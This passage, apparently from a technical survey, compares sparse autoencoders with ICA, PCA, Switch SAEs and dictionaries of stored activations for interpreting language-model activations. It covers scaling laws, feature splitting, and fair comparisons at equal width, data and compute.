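The ICA Lens web page, *Independent Component Analysis for LLM activations*, gives the second explanation for the results at $N$ = 500. On Gemma, 500 features are 11% of ICA's one-sided features but 3% of a 16,384-atom SAE's. On GPT-2 Small, they are about a third of ICA's. Removing the same number of features therefore does very different amounts of damage. Removing the same share of each dictionary would also be reasonable, and reporting both results would show how much the ranking depends on that choice. Liu and Han also warn against relying on this test alone, because an audit of *SAEBench* found it sensitive to its settings.

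Annotators also inspected 150 randomly chosen ICA directions, 50 from each model, and labeled 127 of them with high confidence. A second expert tested those labels on new sentences and found full support for 121 and partial support for the other 6. This shows that most ICA directions are readable, but the annotators didn't label SAE atoms in the same way, so the results can't show which method is more readable.

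ICA and SAEs find partly overlapping directions. For the 50 sampled Gemma directions, cosine similarity to the closest SAE atom ranged from 0.09 to 0.73, with a median of 0.43. The best match among 16,384 random atoms would be about 0.1, so the median is far above chance, but the lowest value is no better than chance.

### The 2023 comparison with PCA and ICA

These results look very different from those of Cunningham and colleagues, whose 2023 paper helped establish SAEs as the better choice. They compared SAEs with PCA, ICA, random directions and individual neurons on Pythia-70M, using automated interpretability scores for 150 features from each method. SAE atoms scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers, about the same as ICA in layer 4, and only slightly higher than the alternatives in the last layer.

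The main comparison did not match width or sparsity. The SAEs had 1,024 atoms, twice the activation's dimension, while PCA and ICA had at most 512. This probably mattered little, because the score was averaged over atoms. The difference in sparsity was a more serious concern, because a PCA or ICA direction is active on about half of all inputs and an SAE atom on far fewer. Cunningham and colleagues checked this by keeping only the $K$ largest PCA or ICA scores on each activation. They set $K$ to the average number of active atoms in an SAE with as many atoms as dimensions, which made both $m$ and $k$ roughly equal across methods. The differences in width and sparsity accounted for only a small part of the SAE's lead.

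The way the researchers chose the 150 features may have mattered more. A forum post on an early version of the work, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, explains that they took the "first" features from each dictionary. An SAE's features are in arbitrary order, so this is effectively a random sample. For PCA, the first features are the directions of greatest variance, which may be easier or harder to describe than the rest.

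ICA's smaller sample is a less likely explanation than it appears, because it was still four times as large as Liu and Han's and came from a space with far fewer dimensions than Gemma's. Liu and Han point instead to the software, a standard ICA program that ran on a CPU without their adjustments for language-model activations. In their tests on GPT-2 Small, fitting without those adjustments failed on most layers.

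The two studies also measured different things. The 2023 study tested how well a short description predicts a typical feature's activity, which favours atoms that respond to one narrow pattern. Sparse probing selects the few features that best separate broad classes such as news topics, and a dense direction can do that well even if it is hard to describe. A direct comparison would require running the 2023 interpretability test on the newer ICA fits and on SAEs with 2,304 or 4,608 atoms and the same number of active features per token.

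## Comparing across widths when results follow scaling laws

A comparison at one dictionary size gives only one point for each method. An SAE's reconstruction error falls fairly smoothly as the SAE gets wider, and researchers describe this trend with scaling laws, formulas that relate error to width or training compute. Plotting error against width for each method shows whether the method that is better at 16,384 atoms is still better at 131,072, and how much wider the other would need to be to match it.

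### Loss against compute

Gao and colleagues fitted two scaling laws to TopK SAEs trained on GPT-4's activations. Both use normalised mean squared error, so a loss of 1 is no better than always guessing the average activation. For the first law, they trained SAEs to the lowest loss they could reach with a given amount of compute:

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}.$$

$C$ is the training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Entering 10²⁰ FLOPs directly gives a loss of 0.091, which would wrongly suggest that the SAE could hardly improve. The experiments use from roughly a billionth to a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute, and the smallest SAEs don't fit the trend.

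The 0.09 is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and the rest is reducible. Halving the reducible loss takes $2^{1/0.084}$, or about 3,800, times as much compute. Ten times as much compute cuts it by 18%. Over the whole fitted range, a ten-thousandfold increase in compute lowers the total loss from 0.41 to 0.24.

### Loss at convergence against width and sparsity

For the second law, Gao and colleagues trained each SAE until its loss had almost stopped falling, however much compute that took. With $m$ for width and $k$ for sparsity, their fit is

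$$L(m,k) = 0.61\,k^{0.26}\,m^{-(0.017\,+\,0.042 \ln k)} + 0.27\,k^{-0.085}.$$

The first term is the reducible loss, and the second is the floor for a given $k$.

| $k$ | Width exponent | Floor | Loss at 16,384 atoms | Extra width that halves the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.163 | 0.199 | 0.507 | 71 times |
| 128 | 0.221 | 0.177 | 0.428 | 23 times |
| 512 | 0.279 | 0.157 | 0.362 | 12 times |

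Extra width helps more when $k$, the number of active atoms, is larger. The scaling law holds only while $k$ is small compared with the activation's dimension, because reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches that dimension.

The floors in the table are far above the 0.09 in the compute law, and no sensible $k$ would bring them that low. All of these floors are extrapolations to SAEs that nobody has trained. Gao and colleagues did not expect a floor at first, and suggest that unstructured noise in the activations could explain it.

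The number of tokens an SAE needs to converge grows as about $m^{0.65}$ on GPT-4. Doubling the width also doubles the arithmetic per token, so the compute needed to converge increases by a factor of about 3.1. On a fixed budget, wide SAEs therefore have to be stopped early, and they should also be tuned differently. Gao and colleagues found that the best learning rate for convergence is about four times smaller than the best one for a fixed budget. Batch size substantially affects the loss at a fixed budget but hardly changes the loss at convergence. Their 16-million-atom SAE did not converge, so they left it out of the second law.

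Whether SAEs are trained to convergence or on a fixed budget matters when comparing them with ITDA, which uses a dictionary of stored activations. ITDA stops improving after about 1.2 million tokens, so its scores across widths already form a convergence curve. SAEs trained on a fixed budget would improve less with width than they could if trained to convergence, particularly at large widths, and ITDA would seem to scale better by comparison than it does.

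### How two methods can swap places

Suppose both methods have a floor of 0.20 and differ only in the reducible part. With 16,384 atoms, method A has a reducible loss of 0.30 and method B has 0.33, but A's width exponent is 0.16 and B's is 0.22. Their curves cross where B's steeper slope has made up for its worse start:

$$\frac{m_{\text{cross}}}{16{,}384} = \left(\frac{0.33}{0.30}\right)^{1/(0.22-0.16)} \approx 4.9.$$

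A wins below about 80,000 atoms and B wins above that, so a paper that tested only 16,384 atoms and one that tested only a million would report clear but opposite results. The crossing point is very sensitive to the exponents. If B's exponent were 0.19 instead of 0.22, the curves would not cross until about 390,000 atoms.

The same TopK design has exponents close to 0.16 at $k$ = 32 and 0.22 at $k$ = 128. Two sweeps with badly matched sparsity can therefore have different slopes even if the methods are equally good.

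### Turning a loss gap into a width ratio

The importance of a small gap in explained variance, such as 0.013, depends on how much width an SAE would need to close it. A method's equivalent width is the width at which an SAE gets the same score with the same $k$. We can read it off a measured curve of SAE score against width.

Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) provide a suitable curve of explained variance against width in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with $k$ = 32 on layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. After 1.28 billion tokens, explained variance was 0.653 with 16,000 atoms, 0.681 with 32,000, 0.703 with 64,000 and 0.720 with 128,000.

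Suppose a stored dictionary with 64,000 atoms scores 0.690. That is 41% of the way from the SAE's score at 32,000 atoms to its score at 64,000. Since the widths double from point to point, an SAE would reach the same score with 32,000 × 2^0.41, or about 42,000 atoms, which is about 0.66 times as many as the stored dictionary has. The table repeats the calculation for other widths, assuming each time that the stored dictionary scores 0.013 below an SAE of the same width.

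| Atoms in both dictionaries | SAE's training tokens | SAE's score | Equivalent SAE width | Worth of one stored atom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 1.28 billion | 0.681 | 23,000 | 0.72 |
| 64,000 | 1.28 billion | 0.703 | 42,000 | 0.66 |
| 128,000 | 1.28 billion | 0.720 | 75,000 | 0.58 |
| 128,000 | 128 million | 0.673 | 31,000 | 0.24 |

The same gap in score corresponds to more width as the dictionaries grow, because each doubling improves the SAE by less. In the last row, the SAEs are undertrained, with a tenth of the tokens. The wide ones gain little from their width, so a small gap in score corresponds to a fourfold difference in the number of atoms.

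The ratio in the last column also lets us convert a result from one matching rule to another. A stored dictionary wins at equal width if each of its atoms is worth more than one SAE atom. At equal parameters the threshold falls to 0.5, because the stored dictionary gets twice as many atoms. At equal encoding compute it rises to 32, because plain matching pursuit makes $k$ passes through the dictionary. The stored dictionaries in the first three rows therefore lose at equal width, win at equal parameters and lose badly at equal encoding compute.

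### When extrapolation is unsafe

Interpolating an equivalent width between two measured points is fairly safe, but extrapolating past the widest SAE is risky because the result depends on the curve's floor, which the data barely determine.

For the four Llama scores at 1.28 billion tokens, the estimated width needed to reach a given score depends on whether the fit includes a floor. A straight-line fit to the unexplained variance on log-log axes assumes no floor and has a slope of 0.10. Subtracting a floor of 0.224 first leaves an almost exact power law with an exponent of 0.38. To reach an explained variance of 0.75, an SAE would need about 370,000 atoms under the first fit and about a million under the second. Koriagin and colleagues fitted all their runs together, with separate terms for width and data, and got an exponent of 0.49 and a floor of 0.24.

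In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) met the same difficulty with 844 public SAEs covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Fitting a floor takes at least three widths, and only six of the 68 layers had that many. They had to assume no floor at the other layers, and they point out that this makes the exponent too small. The exponents still varied a lot with depth. They were low in the middle layers, and the peak was within about 0.03 of Gao and colleagues' value for GPT-4 at a similar relative depth.

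Zaher and colleagues link these differences to the shape of the activations. Exponents were lower where the activations were more curved and varied in more independent directions. To separate the two effects, they trained SAEs on 150 artificial datasets. The number of independent directions mainly determined how fast the loss fell with width, while curvature mainly determined the loss left at the largest width. The Gemma results are harder to interpret because the public SAEs' training budgets also vary with width. Still, a slope measured at one layer is a poor basis for converting a loss gap at another.

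A good test of a scaling law is to fit it without the widest SAE and see how well it predicts that SAE's results. Koriagin and colleagues did this with their 128,000-atom SAEs. The prediction worked at 1.28 billion tokens but was less accurate at smaller budgets, where the widest SAEs had not finished improving.

### Evidence that methods scale differently

Scaling slopes differ even among SAE designs. Gao and colleagues found that, at a sparsity of 128, loss fell faster with width for TopK than for ReLU SAEs, so a test at small width understates TopK's advantage. They also found that larger language models needed wider SAEs to reach the same loss at the same $k$, and that loss fell more slowly with width for these models.

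The most relevant evidence for training-free methods concerns the encoder. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* compares four ordinary SAE designs with MP-SAE, which learns its atoms by gradient descent but encodes with matching pursuit. All five reconstruct MNIST images of handwritten digits. With $k$ fixed at 10, MP-SAE kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the ordinary SAEs levelled off. MP-SAE also had half as many parameters at each width, because it has no encoder matrix.

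The paper's explanation is that one-pass encoders work well only when atoms overlap little, while matching pursuit can handle the extra overlap forced by adding atoms in a space of fixed dimension. The atoms in MP-SAE's dictionary overlapped more than those in the other dictionaries, but the ones it selected for any one image overlapped less. If this explanation is right, a dictionary of stored activations could also gain more from width than an SAE does, because it uses the same kind of search. Running matching pursuit on the SAE's atoms at every width would show how much of any difference in slope comes from the encoder.

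We can't tell from MNIST whether the same thing happens in language models. It has ten kinds of digit made from a limited set of pen strokes, so a dictionary can soon run out of new things to represent. Text contains a great many rare concepts, and there is direct evidence that ordinary SAEs on language models do not level off at similar multiples of the input dimension. The Llama SAEs above still gained 1.7 points of explained variance when their width doubled from 64,000 to 128,000 atoms. The paper also tests MP-SAE on four large vision models, where it reconstructs better at equal sparsity, but those tests vary $k$ at a single width, so they can't be used to estimate slopes.

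### Why better reconstruction can come without better features

When a wider SAE is trained on the same activations, some of the new atoms represent things the smaller SAE missed, and others divide up what it already represented. In a well-known example of this feature splitting, one atom for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three atoms in a larger SAE, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

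In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask measured how common each outcome is by moving atoms between SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small. In one experiment, they added each atom of a 1,536-atom SAE in turn to a 768-atom SAE. They called an atom novel if its cosine similarity to every atom in the smaller SAE was at most 0.7.

| Atoms from the larger SAE | Number | Reduced the smaller SAE's error | Increased it |
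|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Similar to an existing atom | 879 | 281 | 598 |

Most of the similar atoms made reconstruction worse because the smaller SAE already represented the same information, and adding it again made the reconstruction overshoot. These atoms are useful only as replacements for their counterparts in the smaller SAE, and swapping them in usually lowered the number of active atoms. The cutoff of 0.7 is somewhat arbitrary, as Bussmann and Leask acknowledge, and nearly a third of the similar atoms did reduce the error. Even so, well over half of the larger SAE's atoms in this experiment were variations on directions that the smaller one already had.

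They also built a combined SAE from the novel atoms of several sizes and retrained its decoder. With 40,214 atoms, it reconstructed activations better than an ordinary SAE with 98,304. By width alone, each of its atoms replaced at least 2.4 ordinary ones, but the combined SAEs also used many more atoms per activation. One with 10,485 atoms used about 110 at a time, against 44 for an ordinary SAE of similar size, so an equivalent width means little unless $k$ is the same.

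Wider SAEs can also merge concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, a 2025 paper that develops the stitching method, gives the example of shapes that come in three colours and three forms. A small SAE can describe each shape with two of six atoms, such as "blue" and "square". A larger one can have an atom for each of the nine combinations and use one per shape. At fixed $k$, this leaves another active atom to reconstruct something else, so the loss falls even though the SAE has learned nothing new about colour or form.

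The same paper looked for such merging in practice by training small SAEs on the atoms of larger ones. An atom for Einstein split into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The paper concludes that no single width is correct and recommends trying several for each task.

Wider SAEs are not necessarily worse overall. Gao and colleagues found that several measures of feature quality mostly improved with width, including how well simple text patterns predict an atom's activity and how narrow an effect removing an atom has on the output. Scores on their probing test also improved, although wider SAEs have a small advantage by chance because the test picks the best atom from a longer list. A sweep should therefore plot at least one measure of feature quality alongside reconstruction.

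### Spending atoms on curved features

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, ask how an SAE would divide its atoms between features if it simply minimised its loss. In their model, the $i$-th most common feature occurs with probability proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. An SAE with $m$ atoms gives $n_i$ of them to feature $i$, and tries to minimise

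$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \quad \text{where } \sum_i n_i = m.$$

If every feature is either present or absent, one atom is enough for each, so a wider SAE learns more features. An SAE of width $m$ learns the $m$ most common ones, and its loss falls as $m^{-\alpha}$.

Some features are not like this. The days of the week, for example, can form a loop in activation space. Michaud and colleagues call such a feature a manifold, and they found that an SAE can keep lowering its loss on a circle by covering it with ever narrower atoms. If the loss on such a feature falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$, the outcome depends on which exponent is larger:

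- **If $\alpha < \beta$,** the number of features found grows in proportion to $m$, and the loss falls as $m^{-\alpha}$.
- **If $\beta < \alpha$,** the number found grows only as $m^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss falls as $m^{-\beta}$.

With $\alpha$ = 0.5 and $\beta$ = 0.05, an SAE with ten times as many atoms would find only five times as many features. One curved feature, or manifold, can be enough to cause this shortfall. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold and the rest were simple, an SAE with 100 million atoms found only 3 million features.

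In both cases the loss follows a power law, so a good scaling curve can't show whether extra atoms represent new features. Michaud and colleagues leave open which case applies to real SAEs. They estimate $\alpha$ at about 0.5 to 0.7 from how often the atoms of two public Gemma SAEs fire. This estimate is weak evidence, because their formula gives a slope of −(1 + $\alpha$), and the slopes they measured, −0.74 and −0.57, would make $\alpha$ negative.

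Their evidence on $\beta$ is more reassuring. When the artificial features lay on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, the loss fell slowly, with $\beta$ near 0.05. When feature strength also varied, which seems more realistic, the SAEs used about two atoms per dimension and then stopped improving. In public SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, few atoms had a near-duplicate. In one SAE with 262,000 atoms that they examined closely, one atom in each nearly identical pair never fired.

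ITDA may be less prone to this problem because it adds an activation only when the existing atoms reconstruct it badly. For example, if the data were a single circle and the search could use two atoms with recalculated weights, ITDA would stop after storing two points in different directions, because they would reconstruct all the others exactly. Real activations mix many features, so whether ITDA avoids the problem in practice needs testing. Plotting each atom's similarity to its nearest neighbour at every width would be a simple check for both methods.

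### Very wide dictionaries and stored activations

Splitting could continue until each ray of data has its own atom. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that an ideal dictionary has this form when it is wide enough. A ray is a half-line that starts at the decoder's offset, so activations on the same ray differ only in their distance from that offset.

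The argument relies on the L1 penalty. Suppose the activation (3, 4) is reconstructed from the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), with an offset of zero. The weights are 3 and 4, so the penalty is 7. An atom in the direction of the activation, (0.6, 0.8), reconstructs it equally well with a weight of 5, which reduces the penalty to 5. When atoms are plentiful, replacing a combination with its own atom always lowers the penalty.

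The penalty's strength, $\lambda$, limits how many atoms this takes. Activations within a distance $\lambda$ of the offset need no atom, and once every reconstruction error is below $\lambda$, another atom can't lower the loss. A toy experiment in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) is consistent with this. In small networks trained on a task with a known number of meaningful features, the number of features found levelled off as the dictionary grew when the penalty was adequate, but kept growing when it was very weak.

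At this limit, learned atoms and stored activations are nearly the same. ITDA's atoms are the directions of stored activations, and an ideal SAE of unlimited width would learn the same kind of atoms, except that it measures directions from the offset instead of from zero. HARP's database of 26 million activations already comes close to having one entry per ray. If an extremely wide SAE tied with a store of activations, the reason could be that the SAE had room to copy its data, so the tie would not show that the stored activations were good features.

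Comparisons are informative only at widths where each atom must be used to represent many activations. Current SAEs are well within that range. An SAE with 16,384 atoms and 500 million training activations has about 30,000 activations per atom, and Gao and colleagues' largest SAE had 2,500.

A direct test of convergence would measure, at several widths, how closely each SAE atom matches its nearest training activation. If the match improves steadily with width, wider SAEs are becoming more like stored dictionaries. The test should first subtract the SAE's offset from the activations.

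Dorrell's result describes an ideal L1 dictionary that can find the best weights for every activation. Real encoders make errors. A TopK SAE also has no penalty on large weights, so replacing two atoms with one helps it only by freeing an atom for something else. Still, there is some evidence that the theory applies to trained SAEs. The theory rules out certain pairs of atoms, such as a "labrador" atom that fires only when a separate "dog" atom also fires. Among 3,700 atoms from a GPT-2 Small SAE, Dorrell found no forbidden pair on the kind of text used in training. An ideal dictionary has to split "dog" into narrower atoms even if the network represents the broader category, so splitting is weak evidence about how the network organises its concepts.

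### Designing a sweep

Fitting a floor requires at least three widths, but a curve with three adjustable numbers can pass through three points exactly, leaving no extra points to check the fit. Five widths over a sixteenfold range is a reasonable target. The table applies Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 trends to such a sweep and gives each value relative to the narrowest SAE.

| Atoms | Largest learning rate that converges | Tokens to convergence | Training compute |
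|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 16,384 | 0.71 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 32,768 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 9.8 |
| 65,536 | 0.35 | 3.9 | 31 |
| 131,072 | 0.25 | 6.1 | 97 |

These values are starting points, and the learning rate still needs tuning at each width. If the best rate is the highest or lowest one tried, the search should extend past it. Using the same learning rate at every width would train some SAEs less well than others and distort the slope. Researchers who can't train to convergence can use a fixed number of tokens, but they should say so when labeling the curve and train the widest SAE for longer to see whether its loss is still falling.

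Similarly, a stored dictionary needs a separate threshold for each width instead of cropping. PCA and ICA each give only one point, so the clearest way to include them is to report the SAE width that gets the same score.

Every setting needs several seeds, and for ITDA a new ordering of the text serves as a seed. Koriagin and colleagues ran each setting in their main experiment only once, so their small differences between neighbouring widths have no error bars. Under the TopK law at $k$ = 32, a change of 0.005 in loss is equivalent to a change in width of about 10% at 16,384 atoms and 15% at 131,072. The widest SAE takes about two thirds of the compute in the table. If three seeds at that width would take too much compute, running three at each of the four smaller widths adds only about 60% to the compute for a single sweep and gives a rough estimate of the noise. Similar scores don't guarantee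 similar atoms, a point made in the subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, so it is worth comparing the atoms across seeds too.

The results should include every measured point, a separate curve for each $k$, and any fitted formula with its floor. Equivalent widths should have a range reflecting variation between seeds. If two curves cross, the paper should report the tested widths on either side of the crossing, for example "between 32,768 and 65,536 atoms". If they don't cross, it can report which method performed better throughout the tested range, but a predicted crossing at a million atoms only justifies training a wider SAE to check it.

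## Comparing at equal training budget

A training budget can be measured in parameters, training tokens, FLOPs or hours on a given machine. The running example compares an SAE of 16,384 atoms on Gemma 2 2B with a stored dictionary of the same size. The SAE has twice as many parameters, trains on about 400 times as many tokens and uses about 60 times as many FLOPs, excluding the compute for running Gemma. Matching the two methods on any one of these measures leaves them far apart on the others.

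### Four budgets

Parameters limit training mainly through memory. Adam, the usual optimiser for SAEs, keeps two running averages for every parameter. Counting the parameter itself and its gradient, training holds four numbers in memory per parameter, or about 1.2 gigabytes for the example SAE at four bytes per number. A stored dictionary has no gradients or running averages, so it needs only 151 megabytes. But a parameter budget doesn't limit how long either method runs or how much data it reads.

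Most training-free methods can be compared with SAEs at an equal token budget, because they also use activations. Random atoms are an exception because they use no tokens, and an SAE can't be trained without any. A token budget can count either distinct activations or every time the method processes an activation. An SAE usually processes each of its 500 million activations once, while ICA processes each of its one million about 230 times per layer.

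FLOPs measure gradient steps and dictionary searches in the same unit, regardless of hardware. The total still depends on whether it includes collecting activations, and a FLOP count estimated from a formula may differ from the number of operations the software performs.

Elapsed time covers everything, including the time a GPU spends waiting for a disk, but it applies to one machine and one implementation.

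### How the Gated SAE study adjusted its baseline

*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al.) adjusted for training compute when comparing Gated SAEs with ordinary ReLU SAEs. At equal width, each training step of a Gated SAE takes 50% more compute because it runs the decoder a second time. To compensate, the paper gave the ReLU SAEs 50% more atoms. The Gated SAEs still reconstructed activations better at a given sparsity, and their lead was larger at equal width.

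The preprint *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) lists widths on Gemma-7B of 196,608 atoms for the ordinary SAEs and 131,072 for the Gated ones, though one sentence in its appendix reverses the two. Giving the ordinary SAEs more tokens instead of more atoms would have helped less, because each run already used about 1.2 billion activations and the loss had levelled off after just over a billion. When one method has compute to spare, a fair comparison uses it in the way that helps that method most.

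The ordinary SAEs were not always wider in practice, because many of their atoms were dead. At layer 6, one ordinary SAE with about 18 active atoms per activation had only 33,000 live atoms, while a Gated SAE with about 14 active had 129,000. Layer 20 offers a better test, because an ordinary SAE with 174,000 live atoms can be compared there with a Gated SAE that had 129,000 and the same sparsity. The ordinary SAE had a cross-entropy loss score of 97.2%, and the Gated SAE scored 98.5%.

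The 50% figure covers only the SAE's own arithmetic. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that total training time usually rose by much less, because much of that time goes to running the language model or reading saved activations from disk.

### Switch SAEs and FLOPs that exist only on paper

*Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) splits an SAE into several smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router that sends each activation to one of them. If only the chosen expert runs, eight experts with 24,576 atoms each (196,608 in total) use about as much compute per activation as one ordinary SAE with 24,576 atoms.

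They trained both kinds on about 820 million activations from GPT-2 Small, and the ranking depended on what they matched:

- At equal FLOPs, Switch SAEs had up to eight times as many atoms as TopK SAEs and reconstructed better at every sparsity tested.
- At equal width, they used up to 128 times fewer FLOPs but reconstructed slightly worse than TopK SAEs.

A likely reason for the second result is that different experts learn the same atoms. In the Switch SAEs, 5–10% of atoms had a near-duplicate, while the TopK SAEs had almost none.

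Mudide and colleagues calculated FLOPs with a formula that counts only the chosen expert's parameters. A reader of the released training code objected that it seemed to run the whole encoder on every input and then mask the other experts' results. If so, the code used far more FLOPs than the graphs showed, though the reader expected the claims to hold for software that skipped the unused experts. The developer replied that wide TopK SAEs took much longer to train and that a version with experts running in parallel was in progress, but gave no training time for a Switch SAE and did not address the masking.

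With eight experts, a training step would take about 2.2 times its theoretical compute if only the encoder's forward pass were run in full, and eight times its theoretical compute if all six matrix products were.

Theoretical FLOPs are useful for judging how efficient a method could become, and executed FLOPs for deciding what to run today. A paper should report both, and should never compare one method's theoretical count with another's executed count. The two counts can also differ for a stored dictionary. In theory, searching it takes little compute while it is small, but if the software reserves space for all 16,384 atoms and compares every activation with every slot, each search takes the full 3.02 billion FLOPs from the start.

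### Adding the cost of harvesting

Running Gemma 2 2B up to its middle layers takes about 2 billion FLOPs per token, half as many as a full forward pass. Collecting 500 million activations therefore takes 10¹⁸ FLOPs, more than four times as many as training the SAE on them.

| Method | Activations | Harvesting FLOPs | FLOPs to make the dictionary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 500 million | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
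| PCA | 200 million | 4.0 × 10¹⁷ | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 4.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| ICA | 1 million | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | About 5 × 10¹⁵ | About 7 × 10¹⁵ |
| Stored activations | 1.2 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | At most 3.6 × 10¹⁵ | At most 6.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| Random atoms | None | None | Negligible | Negligible |

With harvesting included, the SAE takes about 200 times as much compute as the stored dictionary, compared with about 60 times without it. The stored dictionary saves compute almost entirely by needing less data. A method that avoided gradient steps but still needed 500 million activations would save only 18% of the SAE's total compute. An SAE that made one pass over 1.2 million activations would take 2.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, about half as much as the stored dictionary.

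PCA has no gradient training and takes very little compute to fit, yet with 200 million activations its total compute is a third of the SAE's. PCA probably needs far fewer activations, since one million would already provide more than 400 for each of Gemma's 2,304 dimensions.

The balance between harvesting and training depends on the size of both the model and the SAE. On Gemma 2 2B, the two are equal when

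$$12mn = 2 \times 10^9, \quad \text{or } m \approx 72{,}000 \text{ atoms.}$$

Training an SAE can take more compute than generating its training activations when the SAE is wider or the model is small. In the Switch SAE experiments on GPT-2 Small, running the model's first eight layers takes about 110 million FLOPs per token, while training the 24,576-atom TopK SAE takes 226 million. At layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B, training a 16,384-atom SAE would account for only about 2% of the total compute.

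### Replaying a smaller set of activations

An SAE can also train on fewer activations by using each one several times. Koriagin and colleagues tested this with 96 SAEs on layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each SAE on a total of 128 million, 640 million or 1.28 billion activations, counting repeats, and varied the number of distinct activations so that each was used between 1 and 128 times.

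Explained variance rose quickly with the number of distinct activations and then levelled off. With 1.28 billion presentations, an SAE with 16,000 atoms needed 20 million distinct activations to come within 0.005 of its best score, and one with 128,000 atoms needed 160 million. The requirement was about 1,250 distinct activations per atom at all four widths tested. Explained variance also levelled off at two other Llama layers, in three Qwen3 models, with TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and on mathematical text and Python code.

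Koriagin and colleagues (ICML 2026) conclude that SAE quality depends mainly on the number of unique activations. The number of times activations are presented also matters until an SAE has trained for long enough. With 128,000 atoms, one pass over 128 million activations gave an explained variance of 0.673, while eight passes over 160 million gave at least 0.715.

Their formula for the value of replay converts $U$ distinct activations, each repeated $R$ times after its first use, into an equivalent number of new ones:

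$$N_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right].$$

A repeated activation is almost as useful as a new one when $R$ is much smaller than $R^*$, but further repeats add almost nothing once $R$ is much larger than $R^*$. The fitted $R^*$ is about 24 for 16,000 atoms and 8 for 128,000, so wide SAEs benefit less from replay.

If these results carry over to Gemma, the SAE in the example needs about 20 million distinct activations for a fair comparison, 17 times as many as ITDA uses rather than 400 times. Saving them at two bytes per number would take 92 gigabytes instead of 2.3 terabytes.

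| SAE baseline | Distinct activations | Presentations | Total FLOPs | Relative to the stored dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual run | 500 million | 500 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 200 times |
| Usual length with replay | 20 million | 500 million | 2.7 × 10¹⁷ | 44 times |
| Equal data, long replay | 1.2 million | 128 million | 6.0 × 10¹⁶ | 10 times |
| Equal data and compute | 1.2 million | 8 million | 6.0 × 10¹⁵ | Equal |
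| Equal data, one pass | 1.2 million | 1.2 million | 2.9 × 10¹⁵ | Half |

Software that skips zeros would reduce the second ratio from 44 to about 13.

A single pass over 1.2 million activations takes 586 training steps and would end while the learning rate was still rising. Replaying the activations removes much of this handicap. At equal data and compute, the SAE gets nearly seven passes, or about 3,900 steps. Under the formula, those 8 million presentations are equivalent to about 7 million new activations, although this extrapolates well below the smallest budget in the study.

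Koriagin and colleagues trained a 16,000-atom SAE on 1 million activations, replayed 128 times. It explained 58.0% of the variance, compared with 65.3% for the best SAE of that width. So an SAE trained on slightly less data than ITDA uses reached almost nine tenths of the best score. Nobody has run ITDA in the same setting, so it is unclear which would explain more variance.

The tolerance of 0.005 saves disk space but can be too loose for comparing methods. On these curves, a difference of 0.005 is equivalent to about 13% more atoms at a width of 16,000 and 23% at 64,000. Halving the tolerance doubled the number of activations needed at three of the four widths. If two methods differ by less than 0.01, the SAE should be trained on more activations than this rule gives.

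### What an SAE loses when it sees less data

SAEs need less training data to reconstruct activations well than to learn stable atoms. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with references trained on 500 million. Cross-entropy loss scores were slightly below the reference at 5 million activations and generally very close to it at 25 million and above. The researchers also paired each atom with its best match in the reference SAE and counted how many pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.7 in both encoder and decoder.

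| SAE on Gemma 2 2B | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |

A researcher who wants to study particular atoms may therefore need far more data than one who only wants good reconstruction. But some of this mismatch would appear even between two full-length runs, because SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts learn different atoms. A second 500-million-activation run would show how much of the mismatch comes from the amount of data.

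Some of the close reconstruction scores are less impressive than they look, because reconstruction is easy when an SAE uses many atoms per activation. One ReLU SAE scored 0.993 when trained on 5 million activations and 0.995 when trained on 500 million, but it used about 1,400 and 1,290 atoms per activation respectively, in a space of 2,304 dimensions.

The smaller runs did not save any harvesting compute either. The researchers ran the language model over the full stream of text and kept 1%, 5% or 10% of the activations, so each run still took about 10¹⁸ FLOPs of harvesting on Gemma. This also made their samples more varied than those from a small harvest. The 1% sample draws on about 490,000 passages of 1,024 tokens, whereas running the model on only 5 million tokens would cover about 4,900 passages. A baseline fitted to a small harvest could do worse.

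Results also depend on which activations are chosen. Selecting activations that were far apart raised automated interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons but gave worse reconstruction than random sampling. ITDA also selects atoms that differ from those it already has, so a stored dictionary and an SAE can use the same pool of activations but weight them very differently.

### Tuning, failed runs and costs already paid

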